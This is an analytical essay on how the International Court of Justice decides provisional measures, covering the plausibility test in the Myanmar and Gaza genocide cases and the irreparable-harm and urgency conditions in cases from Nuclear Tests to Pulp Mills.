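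The court answered in a single paragraph that the gravity of the allegations did not require it to determine, at that stage, whether genocidal intent existed. It found that the facts and circumstances it had described were enough to make plausible both the right of the Rohingya to protection from genocide and related acts and The Gambia's right to seek Myanmar's compliance with the Convention.

This answer did not quite address Myanmar's request. Myanmar wanted the court to decide whether genocidal intent was plausible, but the court declined to decide whether it existed, leaving open whether intent must at least be plausible. Because the court's paragraph comes straight after a long account of the UN mission's conclusions about intent, a reader can reasonably think either that the judges required plausible intent and found it, or that they thought it unnecessary.

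All 17 judges voted for the order, including Claus Kress, whom Myanmar had chosen as its judge for the case. They indicated four measures:

1. Myanmar must take all measures within its power to prevent the killing of Rohingya, serious harm to them, living conditions calculated to destroy them, and measures intended to prevent births among them.
2. It must ensure that its military, and any irregular forces it directs or supports, do not commit these acts, or conspire, attempt or incite others to commit genocide.
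3. It must preserve evidence related to the allegations.
4. It must report to the court within four months, and then every six months until the final decision.

The judges declined The Gambia's request to make Myanmar admit UN investigators. The first two measures largely repeated duties that Myanmar already had under the Convention, which probably helped make the vote unanimous. A judge who doubted that Myanmar was committing genocide could still support an order not to commit it, because an innocent state would lose little by obeying. The Gambia had not asked the court to stop Myanmar's military operations altogether, a measure that would have harmed Myanmar much more if the accusation proved wrong.

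### Myanmar: the judgment of November 2026

The court decided the merits almost seven years after its order, finding by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), a post by the international lawyer Marko Milanovic published on EJIL: Talk! on the day of the judgment, sets out the test the judges applied. As in Bosnia's case, the evidence must be fully convincing, and judges may infer genocidal intent from circumstances only if it is the "only reasonable inference" available.

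*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026), a guide drawn from the judgment and the dissent, reports that the court accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths and found that about 392 villages had been partly or wholly destroyed. Myanmar maintained that it had been fighting an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, which had attacked police and army posts. The judges accepted that these attacks took place but found many features of Myanmar's operations inconsistent with an intent to fight insurgents.

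The table of contents of the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) lists the factors the judges examined, including discriminatory laws and hate speech against the Rohingya, the selective targeting of their villages, sexual violence, and attacks on children. The judges also considered the resettlement of other communities in areas where Rohingya villages had burned.

The Gambia did not prove everything it had alleged. By 14 votes to one, the court found that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. It also did not find conclusive proof that Myanmar had imposed measures to prevent births in the group. The court's 2020 order had covered both kinds of conduct, so for nearly seven years Myanmar was bound by an order based partly on allegations that The Gambia did not prove. This probably placed little extra burden on Myanmar,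 since the Convention already prohibited that conduct, but it shows how broadly the court protects rights once it has found them plausible.

Judges Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham, Xue, Nolte and Kress dissented jointly. They accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations. But they thought that an aim of driving the Rohingya out or punishing them collectively could also reasonably explain what the forces did, so genocidal intent was not the only reasonable inference. On Milanovic's reading, they would have reached the same conclusion even if they had treated all the evidence as fully proven. The dissenters and the majority disagreed mostly about what a court could infer from the facts.

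The dissenters also accused the majority of keeping the old standard in name while handling evidence more flexibly. In the earlier cases that Bosnia and Croatia brought over the wars in the former Yugoslavia, the ICJ could rely on judgments from a criminal tribunal that had tried individual suspects. In Myanmar's case it relied mainly on UN investigators. Milanovic thinks the majority stayed within a reasonable reading of the definition of genocide, but he agrees that its approach to fact-finding was more flexible than before.

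Seven of the judges who voted in 2026 had also voted for the unanimous order in 2020. Five of them (Sebutinde, Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Kress) now dissented, and only Yuji Iwasawa and Navi Pillay found genocide. A judge can consistently think that a body of UN findings justifies protection for a vulnerable people and that it doesn't prove genocide to the standard for a final judgment. But the votes show how far apart the two standards are. The five dissented even though the record had grown since the order to include witness testimony in court and reports from a second UN investigative body.

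Bosnia's case against Serbia supports the same conclusion. The court indicated measures in 1993, before it had a plausibility test. In its 2007 judgment, as Barak notes, it found genocidal intent only in the massacre at Srebrenica and not in other widespread atrocities. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent that genocide, not for committing it. An interim order in a genocide case is therefore weak evidence that the applicant will win on its main claim.

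Yet the Myanmar judgment also gives the best argument for a low threshold. If the court had adopted Myanmar's test in 2020, some of the later dissenters might well have refused the order, since they thought in 2026 that other explanations were reasonable. The court would then have withheld protection from people it later recognised as victims of genocide. The argument has a limit, because most of the killing took place in 2017, before anyone had asked the court to act. The order could protect only the roughly 600,000 Rohingya still in Rakhine State in 2019.

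### Gaza: what the judges found plausible in January 2024

On 7 October 2023 Hamas and other armed groups attacked Israel from the Gaza Strip, killed more than 1,200 people and abducted some 240. Israel responded with a large military operation by land, air and sea. South Africa accused Israel of genocide on 29 December and requested nine measures, the first of which was the immediate suspension of Israel's military operations in Gaza.

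South Africa argued its case on both readings of plausibility. It said that its rights were "grounded in a possible interpretation" of the Convention, using the formula from Belgium's case against Senegal, and that Israel's conduct in Gaza and the statements of Israeli officials showed genocidal intent. Israel replied that the court had to consider the facts, including whether a breach was possible, rather than simply declare the rights plausible. It said that it was trying to defend itself and free the hostages, that it took steps to limit harm to civilians and let in aid, and that the officials' statements were misleading or did not reflect government policy. It considered the laws of war the right framework for the conflict and asked the judges to balance South Africa's rights against its own right of self-defence.

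In its *Order of 26 January 2024* (2024), the International Court of Justice concluded that "at least some of the rights" South Africa claimed were plausible, and it named two. The first was the right of the Palestinians in Gaza to be protected from genocide and from related acts prohibited by the Genocide Convention, including conspiracy, attempt, complicity, and direct and public incitement. The second was South Africa's right to seek Israel's compliance with the Convention.

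The judges drew first on UN reports about conditions in Gaza. These listed 25,700 dead and over 63,000 injured, although the court noted that nobody could independently verify figures from Gaza. About 1.7 million of Gaza's just over two million people had left their homes. The World Health Organization reported that 93 per cent of the population faced crisis levels of hunger. Martin Griffiths, the UN's head of humanitarian affairs, called Gaza "uninhabitable".

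The judges then turned to statements by Israeli officials. Defence minister Yoav Gallant had announced a "complete siege" with no electricity, food or fuel, and told troops that they were fighting "human animals". President Isaac Herzog had said that "an entire nation" was responsible, while insisting in the same statement that Israel was following international law. Israel Katz, then energy minister, had written that the people of Gaza would not get a drop of water "until they leave the world". The judges also noted that 37 UN human rights experts had described some of this rhetoric as discernibly genocidal.

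The UN agencies described suffering and destruction, and the experts criticised what officials had said. But no investigative body had weighed the evidence and made a finding about Israel's intent, as the Myanmar mission had about Myanmar's. The judges mentioned intent when they set out the definition of genocide and when they explained what the first measure prohibited, but they never wrote that Israel's genocidal intent was plausible, or that it did not need to be.

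The Court rejected the request to suspend the military operation and indicated six other measures. Two judges, Julia Sebutinde of Uganda and Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court whom Israel had chosen as its judge for the case, voted against four of them. Barak joined the majority on incitement and humanitarian aid, so only Sebutinde opposed those two.

### Three judges on intent

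Of the judges who voted for the order, Georg Nolte explained his vote most fully, in *Declaration of Judge Nolte* (2024). Drawing on the 2017 order on terrorism financing and the Myanmar order, he wrote that an applicant must offer some evidence for its allegations, including any essential mental element. In his view, the court had found the Rohingya's rights plausible because the UN mission had examined intent, considered other explanations such as security, and still concluded that an inference of genocidal intent was justified. He read the court's reply to Myanmar as a refusal to make a definite finding, so he thought plausible intent was still required.

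Applying this standard, Nolte was not persuaded that Israel was plausibly conducting its military operation with genocidal intent. He did not expect South Africa to have a detailed UN investigation so early in the war, but he thought it had to do more than point to the terrible death and destruction. In his view, it also had to address Israel's stated aims, its calls for civilians to evacuate, its official policy and orders not to target them, and the aid it allowed in. He wrote that these facts made it "at least plausible" that the operation was not genocidal.

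That last step is weaker than it looks, because two opposite explanations can both be plausible, just as two states can both have a plausible title to the same land. If a plausible innocent explanation made the guilty one implausible, Nolte's test would be close to the one Myanmar had proposed without success. His comparison of the evidence is a better point, because South Africa had no evidence of intent that resembled the reports in the Myanmar case.

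Nolte nevertheless voted for all six measures, and his reasons show how narrow the basis for an order can be. High-ranking officials had used dehumanising and indiscriminate language about Palestinians, and South Africa had evidence, which Israel did not contradict, that soldiers had repeated the inflammatory parts in a threatening way. Nolte thought that Israel might be failing to prevent and punish incitement to genocide, and that the statements could add to the risk of other genocidal acts. He also gave weight to the UN agencies' account of the lack of food. The Convention protects people from incitement as well as from genocide itself, so he could find some of the Palestinians' rights plausible without finding it plausible that Israel's army was committing genocide.

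In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sebutinde* (2024), Sebutinde thought that South Africa had failed on nearly every condition. She accepted that genocidal intent did not have to be the only possible inference at this stage, but she looked for some indicators of it and found none. She thought that South Africa had taken officials' statements out of context, since the vast majority referred to Hamas. In her view, Israel's targeted attacks, warnings to civilians and help with aid ruled out genocidal intent. She also considered most of the measures redundant because they repeated what the Convention already required.

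Sebutinde's position on the standard of proof is close to Nolte's, but her finding goes much further. He concluded that South Africa had not shown enough, while she concluded that the intent was absent. To do so, she had to accept contested claims, such as Israel's account of how it chose its targets, after a two-day hearing without witnesses. If the evidence in January 2024 was too thin to support a finding of plausible intent, it could not rule out intent either.

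Sebutinde had a more practical objection to South Africa's first request, for a suspension of Israel's military operations. Hamas was not and could not be a party to the case, so a suspension would have bound only Israel. She called it unrealistic to expect Israel to stop fighting while Hamas went on attacking it and holding hostages. She also pointed out that the court had not ordered a halt to all military operations in the Bosnian or Myanmar cases.

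Barak agreed that the standard at this stage is lower than at the merits, but he wanted "some proof of intent", at least enough to make a claim of genocide plausible. He objected that the court had found the Palestinians' right plausible "with scant evidence", and contrasted this with two years of investigation in Myanmar. He also thought the laws of war, not the Genocide Convention, were the right framework for judging what had happened in Gaza.

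All three judges wanted evidence of intent, and none thought South Africa had shown that such intent was plausible for the military operation as a whole. The other 14 judges may have disagreed with them about the evidence or about whether it was needed, and the reasoning they signed is compatible with either explanation.

### Did the court find genocide plausible?

In the January order, the court applied the word "plausible" to the rights that South Africa claimed, and wrote that it did not have to establish whether Israel had breached the Convention. Sebutinde warned readers in her dissent not to treat the measures as a finding that Israel had. Many people still understood the order to mean that the court had found it plausible that Israel was committing genocide. Prashad (2024), in *Gaza*, for instance, reported that the judges had found "plausible" evidence of a genocide against the Palestinians,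 and cited the paragraph on rights.

Joan Donoghue, the court's president when it made the order, corrected the common account of the ruling in a BBC interview in April 2024, after she had left the bench. She said the court had decided that the Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, and that South Africa had the right to bring the claim. The court had also found a risk of irreparable harm to the Palestinians' right, but it had not decided that the claim of genocide was plausible.

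She was right about the wording of the order, but her correction does not explain why the judges relied on facts about the war. They could have said in one sentence that Palestinians, like every national or ethnic group, have a right not to be victims of genocide. Instead they spent eight paragraphs on deaths, hunger, displacement and the words of Israeli ministers, and then wrote that these "facts and circumstances" were sufficient to make the rights plausible. Such facts can affect how plausible it is that someone is violating the treaty's protection or may soon do so, but not whether the treaty protects people.

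Critics of the distinction between a plausible right and a plausible claim argue that it is mostly verbal once the judges have started to look at evidence of a breach. Jonathan Sumption, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, told the BBC that he found it barely arguable that the court had merely accepted an abstract right not to suffer genocide. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Order of 26 January 2024* (2024) lists the "relevance of conduct for plausibility finding" among the themes of a declaration by Judge Dalveer Bhandari, who voted for the order.

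The critics are right that the finding had a factual side, but that does not make the popular version accurate. The facts could support the order without supporting an accusation of genocide against the Israeli state, as Nolte's vote shows. He found the claim that the military operation was genocidal implausible, but still agreed that some of the rights were plausible because of incitement and the shortage of food. Other judges in the majority may have thought genocide itself plausible, but they did not say so together. The fairest description of the order is that the court saw enough evidence of a possible breach of the Convention to protect the people at risk, without specifying which breach.

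The ICJ judges could have prevented much of the confusion by stating exactly what they found plausible. This mattered less in the Myanmar case in 2020 because a UN mission had made findings on intent. In the Gaza case, the evidence was weaker and the audience much larger, and the same formula allowed each side to claim support from the same paragraph.

### The orders of March and May 2024

In February 2024, South Africa asked the court to act over an expected Israeli offensive in Rafah, the southern Gaza city where more than a million displaced people were sheltering. The court declined to add new measures and told Israel to carry out the existing ones. Later requests from South Africa led to new orders in March and May.

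| Order | What Israel must do | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Prevent genocidal acts; keep its military from committing them; preserve evidence; report within a month | 15–2 |
| 26 January | Prevent and punish incitement; enable basic services and humanitarian aid | 16–1 |
| 28 March | Ensure aid at scale, in cooperation with the UN, including through more land crossings | Unanimous |
| 28 March | Keep its military from violating the Palestinians' rights under the Convention, including by blocking aid; report within a month | 15–1 |
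| 24 May | Halt its Rafah offensive, on disputed terms; keep the Rafah crossing open for aid; admit UN investigators; report within a month | 13–2 |

Plausibility mattered much less after January. In both later orders, the judges recalled their earlier finding and saw no reason to revisit it, so the argument moved to how far conditions had worsened. In March they wrote that famine was no longer only a risk in Gaza but was setting in. In a second *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Barak*, Barak (2024) stressed that the court had again refused to suspend the military operation. He said the March order reaffirmed the January one and strengthened Israel's duties on basic services and aid.

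The May order went further. Israel had begun a ground offensive in Rafah, and hundreds of thousands of people had fled the city. The court required Israel to halt "its military offensive, and any other action in the Rafah Governorate, which may inflict" living conditions on Palestinians in Gaza that could physically destroy the group. The judges immediately disagreed about what this requirement meant.

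The order's meaning depends on whether the words "which may inflict" apply only to "any other action" or also to the Rafah offensive. Judge Dire Tladi took the first view, under which Israel had to stop the offensive altogether. He wrote that the court had explicitly ordered Israel to halt it, although Israel could still defend itself against specific attacks. Nolte took the second view, under which Israel could continue the offensive as long as it did not create the conditions the order describes.

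In his dissenting opinion, Judge ad hoc Barak (2024) wrote that the court had once again rejected South Africa's request for a complete halt and withdrawal. Sebutinde, who also dissented, wrote that Israel could keep fighting Hamas and trying to free the hostages if it respected the Convention and the court's measures (International Court of Justice, 2024). The Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation in Jerusalem, called the order's wording ambiguous, "perhaps purposefully so", and read the order as limited.

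The vague wording probably helped secure 13 votes, but the respondent needed to know whether it had to stop the offensive. The court made the order because of the offensive and described the resulting conditions as disastrous, which supports Tladi's reading. But the grammar allows both readings, and a government under a binding order will naturally choose the less restrictive one.

The wording also dealt with intent in a new way. The Convention prohibits "deliberately inflicting" living conditions "calculated" to destroy a group. The Rafah measure instead covered actions that "may inflict" conditions that "could" destroy it. Without the two words about intent, Israel had to avoid a dangerous result whatever its purpose. This makes sense for an interim order, because a respondent can obey it without admitting anything about its motives. But the court was also restricting a military operation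 that might not have been genocidal, based on a right against intentional destruction that it had found plausible without a clear finding on intent.

### The Gaza case in late 2026

Milanovic still listed the Gaza case among the court's pending genocide cases on 19 November 2026, the day of the Myanmar judgment. South Africa had filed its full written case in October 2024, and the court had extended Israel's deadline to respond from July 2025 into 2026. The judges have not decided whether Israel has committed genocide, or made a final ruling on whether they have jurisdiction over the claim. In December 2025, the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq (2025) was still calling on other states to make Israel comply with all three orders of 2024.

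The evidence has changed since January 2024. In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza, a finding that Israel rejected. South Africa can now cite an investigation that addresses intent, which was the main thing its first request lacked. (The commission's chair was Navi Pillay, who also sat in the Myanmar case as the judge The Gambia had chosen.)

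*Myanmar becomes first state found responsible for genocide by UN court* (Bragg, 2026) reported that the Myanmar ruling could have extensive implications for South Africa's case. The court's handling of evidence probably helps South Africa, because the majority inferred genocidal intent largely from the work of UN investigators. But South Africa must still meet the same standard by showing that genocidal intent is the only reasonable explanation for Israel's conduct, and Israel can point to the war with Hamas as another explanation. Milanovic also notes that the court's membership is changing. Because the Myanmar vote was nine to six, a few new judges could decide how far its approach extends.

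### Nicaragua v. Germany: a refusal on other grounds

In March 2024 Nicaragua sued Germany, accusing it of breaching the Genocide Convention and the laws of war by supplying weapons to Israel and suspending money for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. Nicaragua asked the court to order Germany to suspend its military assistance to Israel and resume funding the agency.

The plausibility question would have been harder here than in South Africa's case because Germany's alleged wrongs depended on the conduct of Israel, which was not a party to the case. The judges would have had to consider whether Israel might be breaching the Convention or the laws of war, and then whether Germany knew enough about it to have a duty to stop its exports. They might also have had to consider whether the court may examine the conduct of such a state.

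The judges avoided nearly all of this. On 30 April 2024 they refused the measures by 15 votes to one, in an order that hardly mentions plausibility and concentrates on what Germany was actually supplying. Germany told the court that the value of its export licences for Israel had fallen from about 200 million euros in October 2023 to about one million in March 2024. Since the Hamas attack it had granted only four licences for weapons of war, two of them for training ammunition. It also had a legal process for checking each export against its international duties. Contributions to UNRWA were voluntary, and no new German payment had fallen due in the weeks after the suspension. The judges concluded that the circumstances did not require them to order provisional measures.

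The court also refused Germany's request to dismiss the case, and it reminded all states of their duties when they transfer arms to parties in an armed conflict. Its refusal to order provisional measures therefore does not show that it considered Nicaragua's rights implausible, just as its orders in South Africa's case do not show that it considered Israel guilty. Nicaragua's request failed because German arms exports to Israel were low in the spring of 2024. If those exports had risen again, Nicaragua could have made a new request based on the same rights.

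## Irreparable harm and urgency

Two of the ICJ's five conditions for provisional measures concern the harm that the applicant fears. Irreparable prejudice means that a later judgment or compensation could not put the harm right, and urgency means that the harm might occur before the final decision. Many requests have failed for lack of risk, including Nicaragua's against Germany.

A harm can meet one condition and not the other. If a state plans to demolish a medieval monastery in ten years, the loss would be irreparable but not urgent, because the court will probably have decided the case by then. If a state is about to impound a cargo of wheat, the harm is urgent, but money can compensate for it.

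The ICJ's current formula, which Owada set out in 2017, combines irreparable harm and urgency by requiring a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable prejudice. The prejudice must be to the rights in dispute, so even a huge loss of some other kind does not count. The court was using the same words by 2014, according to HSF Kramer's law firm note *ICJ orders provisional measures in proceedings between East Timor and Australia* (2014). In the ICJ's earlier order in *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991), urgency meant that prejudicial action was "likely to be taken" before the judgment. A real risk sounds less demanding than a likelihood, so applicants today may have to show a slightly lower probability of harm, though the court has never said that it meant to lower the standard.

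The International Court of Justice has not said how much evidence of risk an applicant needs. In the Tehran hostages case of 1979, it accepted "a serious possibility" of irreparable harm to people in captivity. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine because acts causing irreparable prejudice could "occur at any moment", as Scoop's *International Court Orders Russia To 'immediately Suspend' Military Operations In Ukraine* reported. Beamguard complains that the court has no clear understanding of urgency and no clear evidentiary standard for it. That criticism is fair, although the vagueness matters little when people are already held hostage or under fire, and much more when a state wants to stop a hazardous or industrial activity whose harm lies in the future and whose dangers the parties dispute.

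### Nuclear fallout and seismic surveys

Between 1966 and 1972, France tested nuclear weapons, including several hydrogen bombs, in the atmosphere over the Pacific. In May 1973 Australia asked the ICJ to order France to stop. France considered that the court manifestly lacked jurisdiction and did not attend the hearing.

In the ICJ's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1973), Australia alleged that fallout from France's earlier tests had spread across the southern hemisphere, left measurable radioactive substances in food and in people, and increased the radiation dose that Australians received. It argued that any resulting injury would be irreparable and that no payment could undo the effects on the sea. France had already replied in a diplomatic note, citing reports from 1967 to 1972 by Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee, which all concluded that the fallout did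 not endanger the population's health.

The judges did not try to resolve this disagreement. They observed that the information before them, including 14 years of reports by the UN's scientific committee on radiation, "does not exclude the possibility" that Australia might later show irreparable damage from the fallout. They also accepted that there was an "immediate possibility" of another test. According to Australia, France had told its own parliament that it did not envisage cancelling the programme, and would not give Australia any test dates. The court voted eight to six to indicate that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. The ICJ (1973) decided a parallel request from New Zealand on the same day.

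It was enough that nobody could rule out damage, which is a very low standard of evidence. Australia did not have to show that damage was likely, or even that its experts were more convincing than the Australian experts France cited.

But the uncertainty in this case was of a limited kind. France was plainly going to test again, and earlier fallout had reached Australia in quantities that scientists could measure. The parties disagreed about what such doses do to people. Australia also claimed a right to decide for itself whether its population should be exposed to artificial radiation at all. Fallout would override that decision permanently, even if nobody fell ill. If that was the harm the judges had in mind, it was close to certain. Their reference to "damage to Australia" suggests that they were thinking of physical effects as well, and the order can be read either way. Its weight as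 a precedent is also limited by the narrow vote and by its date, since in 1973 a judge could still regard such an order as advice. (France tested again that summer.)

Three years later the court was much less receptive to a claim of possible harm. Greece and Turkey both claimed parts of the continental shelf (the seabed beyond the coast) in the Aegean. In August 1976 a Turkish research ship, the *MTA Sismik I*, surveyed areas that Greece considered its own. Greece asked the court to stop all exploration there, arguing that a coastal state has an exclusive right to knowledge about its shelf. It said that if Turkey found out where the oil was and spread the information, Greece would be in a weaker position when it sold licences, and would permanently lose some control over its energy policy. Turkey replied in writing that surveys took away no one's rights, and that it could compensate Greece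 for any harm.

In the ICJ's *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case (Greece v. Turkey)* (1976), the judges considered the physical nature of Turkey's surveys, in which a ship set off small underwater explosions and used the sound waves to map the rock below. Greece did not allege any damage to the seabed, and Turkey had neither built anything on it nor taken anything from it. The judges accepted that the surveys might infringe Greece's exclusive rights, but wrote that the possibility of such prejudice "does not, by itself, suffice" for provisional measures and that this infringement might be "capable of reparation by appropriate means". The court refused the request by twelve votes to one, according to its summary, the ICJ's *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case (Interim Protection)* (1976).

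The majority's answer to Greece was inadequate. Once Turkish geologists know where the oil is, Greece cannot regain its exclusive knowledge, so the loss is literally irreversible. The majority presumably thought that money could compensate for it, but they never said what the "appropriate means" would be. Michel Stassinopoulos, the judge whom Greece had chosen, wrote in a dissent published by the ICJ (1976) that the court does not take "irreparable" literally and considers the prejudice in its circumstances. He was arguing for Greece, whose sovereign rights he thought were suffering grave and irreparable prejudice, but the same flexibility let the majority treat the loss of exclusive knowledge as something that Turkey could pay for.

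### Building at the state's own risk

Large construction projects raise a different problem because the harm usually comes at the end, after years of work, when the project may be too expensive to undo.

Denmark planned to bridge the Great Belt, a strait between the Baltic and the North Sea, with 65 metres of clearance for ships. Finnish shipyards had built drill ships and oil rigs since 1972 and had sent most of them out through this strait. Some needed much more clearance, and Denmark spoke of heights of up to 170 metres. The other open route, the Sound, was less than eight metres deep, compared with 17 in the Great Belt. Finland sued in May 1991 and asked the court to stop any construction that would block the passage.

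Denmark argued that most rigs could use the Sound, and that the rest could pass under the bridge if the yards added part of the drilling tower afterwards. The judges did not accept this, because Finland claimed the right to take its rigs through the Great Belt intact, as before, and the judges could not assume at this stage that a costlier or less convenient route would be an adequate substitute. They added that works obstructing the strait before judgment might have justified an order. But Denmark had assured them that there would be no physical obstruction before the end of 1994, and they expected to decide the case by then, so they unanimously refused the request.

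Finland also argued that the harm had already begun because the bridge was driving customers away from its shipyards. But it could not identify any invitation to tender for a rig that would have to leave the Baltic after 1994, and it had no evidence that the bridge explained the fall in orders. Its better argument was that each finished part of the project made the rest harder to redesign. Denmark almost conceded this point when it contended that, if it lost, it should only have to pay damages, because changing the bridge would be excessively onerous. The judges answered that a court could in principle order a state to modify or dismantle works that infringed another state's rights. Denmark therefore had to decide whether to keep building despite that risk.

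This reasoning assumes that a court would actually order a finished bridge demolished. The pulp mills dispute gives some reason to doubt that. In its request of May 2006, on which Judge Abraham wrote his opinion, Argentina asked for a halt to two mills, Orion and CMB. It called the site "the worst imaginable" for the river and described environmental damage as "a very serious probability". It said that Uruguay had set emission limits for one mill at more than 12 times the average for similar Canadian plants. It also cited studies, commissioned by a prospective lender, that had found serious unresolved issues.

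Uruguay relied on its own environmental assessments, European technical standards and the permits the mills still needed before they could open. It also said that a suspension could end both projects, which were the largest foreign investment in its history and were expected to add two per cent to its national income.

In *Pulp Mills* (2006), the ICJ considered the construction of the mills separately from their operation. It found no evidence that construction itself threatened the river. Argentina had provided no evidence suggesting that pollution from the mills' operation would cause irreparable damage, and the two states had a joint commission to control water quality. The threat was also not imminent, because one mill would not open before August 2007 and the other not before June 2008. If Uruguay had failed to consult Argentina properly before authorising the mills, the court could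 remedy that in its judgment. Uruguay, like Denmark, was building at its own risk. The news agency IPS reported the vote as 14 to one.

The point about timing is hard to reconcile with the Great Belt order of 1991, in which the judges compared the date of the harm with the expected date of judgment. Argentina made the same comparison in 2006 and warned that both mills would be running before the court could decide. It was right about Orion, which started up in November 2007, before the judgment in April 2010, but the company behind CMB gave up the site. The judges seem to have thought in July 2006 that pollution at least a year away was too distant for an order. That is defensible if the applicant can return to the court when the date is closer, and Uruguay had pointed out that Argentina could do so.

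The 2010 judgment largely vindicated the refusal on the river, since the court found that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the water. The court also found that Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and consult Argentina before authorising the mills, a breach the judges had thought they could remedy later. It left the mill in place and remedied that breach with a declaration that Uruguay had been wrong.

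By then Uruguay had lost a request of its own. From November 2006, Argentine protesters blocked the road to a bridge that normally carried 91 per cent of Uruguay's exports to Argentina. Uruguay put its likely losses at hundreds of millions of dollars. It said the protesters wanted to force it to give up the Orion mill, and that Argentina was letting them. Uruguay argued that the loss of the mill would be irreparable, and that the judges should look at the urgency of "the activity causing the harm, not necessarily the harm itself". Argentina replied that the roadblocks were sporadic, that trade had grown and that the mill was already 70 per cent built.

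In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2007), the ICJ noted that construction had made good progress despite the blockades. It was not convinced that Uruguay's right to build the mill faced irreparable prejudice, and Uruguay had not shown that any such risk was imminent. The court did not decide whether the blockades had damaged Uruguay's economy, because the river treaty, the only basis for the case, gave Uruguay no right to uninterrupted trade. The vote was again 14 to one, and in both years the only dissenter was the judge chosen by the state requesting the order.

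### When a promise removes the urgency

Denmark's assurance in 1991 was mostly a statement about its building schedule. A respondent can go further and promise not to do what the applicant fears, as Senegal did when it undertook to keep Hissène Habré in the country. If the promise is good enough, there is no longer a real and imminent risk, and the request fails.

Ecuador won in this way in 2024. In April its police had stormed the Mexican embassy in Quito to arrest a former vice-president of Ecuador, and Mexico asked the ICJ for an order protecting its diplomatic premises, property and archives. JURIST's *ICJ rejects Mexico's request for preventive measures against Ecuador to protect embassy* (2024) reported that Ecuador had already promised this protection in a diplomatic note and also gave the court assurances "as a measure of goodwill". Ecuador even offered to have the assurances recorded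 in an order (ICJ, 2024).

The court's president, Nawaf Salam, said that Ecuador's pledges "encompass the concerns expressed by Mexico", as AP reported in Newsday. In its press release, the ICJ (2024) explained that the assurances created binding legal obligations for Ecuador, so there was "at present no urgency". All the judges agreed.

The judges accepted Ecuador's word even though it had broken into the embassy only weeks before. A formal promise to the court creates a duty, and international courts presume that states will perform their duties in good faith. Mexico therefore got much of what an order would have given it, but not the protection of LaGrand, under which disobeying an order is a wrong in itself. The words "at present" left room for a new request if Ecuador broke its promise.

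Australia made a narrower promise in 2014, which the court found insufficient. Australia had seized the papers of Timor-Leste's lawyer while the two states were in arbitration over a treaty on oil and gas in the Timor Sea. Its attorney-general undertook in writing that nobody involved in the arbitration or in negotiations about those resources would see the material. The judges had no doubt that Australia would honour this, and thought that it reduced the risk considerably. But officials could still read the documents for national security purposes, and the information could then reach other people. Australia had also agreed to keep the material sealed only until the court ruled on the request for provisional measures. The court ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed and to make sure that nobody used them against Timor-Leste while the case lasted.

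Good faith was not the issue in either case. Ecuador promised everything that Mexico was worried about, while Australia kept an exception, and even a small exception is dangerous when one leak could destroy the confidentiality for good. (Greece might fairly have asked why the judges of 1976 had not taken its own secrets so seriously. The likeliest answer is that geological data has a market price, while an opponent who has read your legal advice has an advantage that nobody can value or take back.)

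The state must also be able to keep its promise. A government can keep its police out of an embassy, but it cannot promise that an accident will not happen. In 2006 the court took note of Uruguay's offer to monitor the river jointly with Argentina, and refused Argentina's remaining requests partly for that reason. Monitoring would have revealed pollution after it had started, which is useful if someone can then shut down the mill.

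### Harm that is improbable or unmeasurable, but immense

Suppose an activity has a very small chance of killing a great many people, or one that nobody can estimate. The harm would clearly be irreparable, but it is much less clear whether the risk is "real and imminent". The ICJ has never had to decide a case quite like this.

If an accident had a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people before the court gave judgment, the expected loss would be a thousand lives. In LaGrand the court acted at once to prevent the almost certain death of one man. A judge who weighed probability and severity together would have a much stronger reason to act against the accident. But the ICJ's formula makes a real risk a separate condition, so a judge who thinks one in a thousand is too remote to be real can refuse the request without considering how many people could die.

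Unlike an English court, the ICJ does not separately compare what each side stands to lose, but it could still take the severity of the harm into account informally. Owada regards risk and urgency as matters of discretion, because Article 41 lets the court act "if it considers that circumstances so require", and the size of a possible disaster is surely one of those circumstances. No order discussed here openly states that a lower probability is enough when the harm is graver.

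When the probability of harm is unknown, the result may depend on which precedent the judges start from. In 1973 the court asked whether the evidence excluded irreparable damage, but in 2006 it asked whether the evidence suggested such damage. If nobody has studied a hazard properly, the evidence does neither, so the applicant would win under the first approach and lose under the second. The court has not explained the difference. It may be partly because scientists already knew that radiation was dangerous and had measured the fallout, whereas Uruguay's mills had not opened and would have a regulator. Owada also counted uncertainty against Ukraine when it requested measures in 2017.

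Judges today would probably start closer to the 2006 approach, which is more recent and fits better with the word "real". An applicant would then need some evidence of how the activity could cause the disaster. With that evidence, it could still rely on the Nuclear Tests order as a good precedent that disagreement among experts about the scale of the harm is no reason to refuse measures. The Aegean order is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because the judges who said that a possibility of prejudice was not enough were talking about prejudice that they thought Turkey could repair.

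An accident is also hard to call imminent, because nobody can predict when it will happen. The 2022 order for Ukraine helps a little, because the judges accepted a danger that could materialise at any moment. But a war was under way there, and the only uncertainty was when and where the next attack would come. Nuclear Tests is more useful. Any cancers from the fallout would have appeared years later, but the judges looked at how soon France might carry out the next test, because the fallout could not be taken back afterwards. It seems, then, that the irreversible step has to be imminent, even if the suffering comes much later.

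For a bridge or a mill, that step is easy to identify, and there is plenty of warning. Some other hazards might pass from harmless preparation to disaster with no visible stage in between. Uruguay's argument that the judges should look at the urgency of the activity was weak for roadblocks, but it would be much stronger for these hazards, because a court that waited for clearer signs of harm might have no later chance to act.

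The court's reasons for refusing Finland and Argentina would not apply to such a case either. It is reasonable to let a state build at its own risk if the worst outcome is that it has to pull down a bridge, but if the worst outcome is mass death in other countries, those countries bear the risk and a judgment could not undo the harm. The right to make a new request based on new facts would not help if the new fact were the disaster itself.

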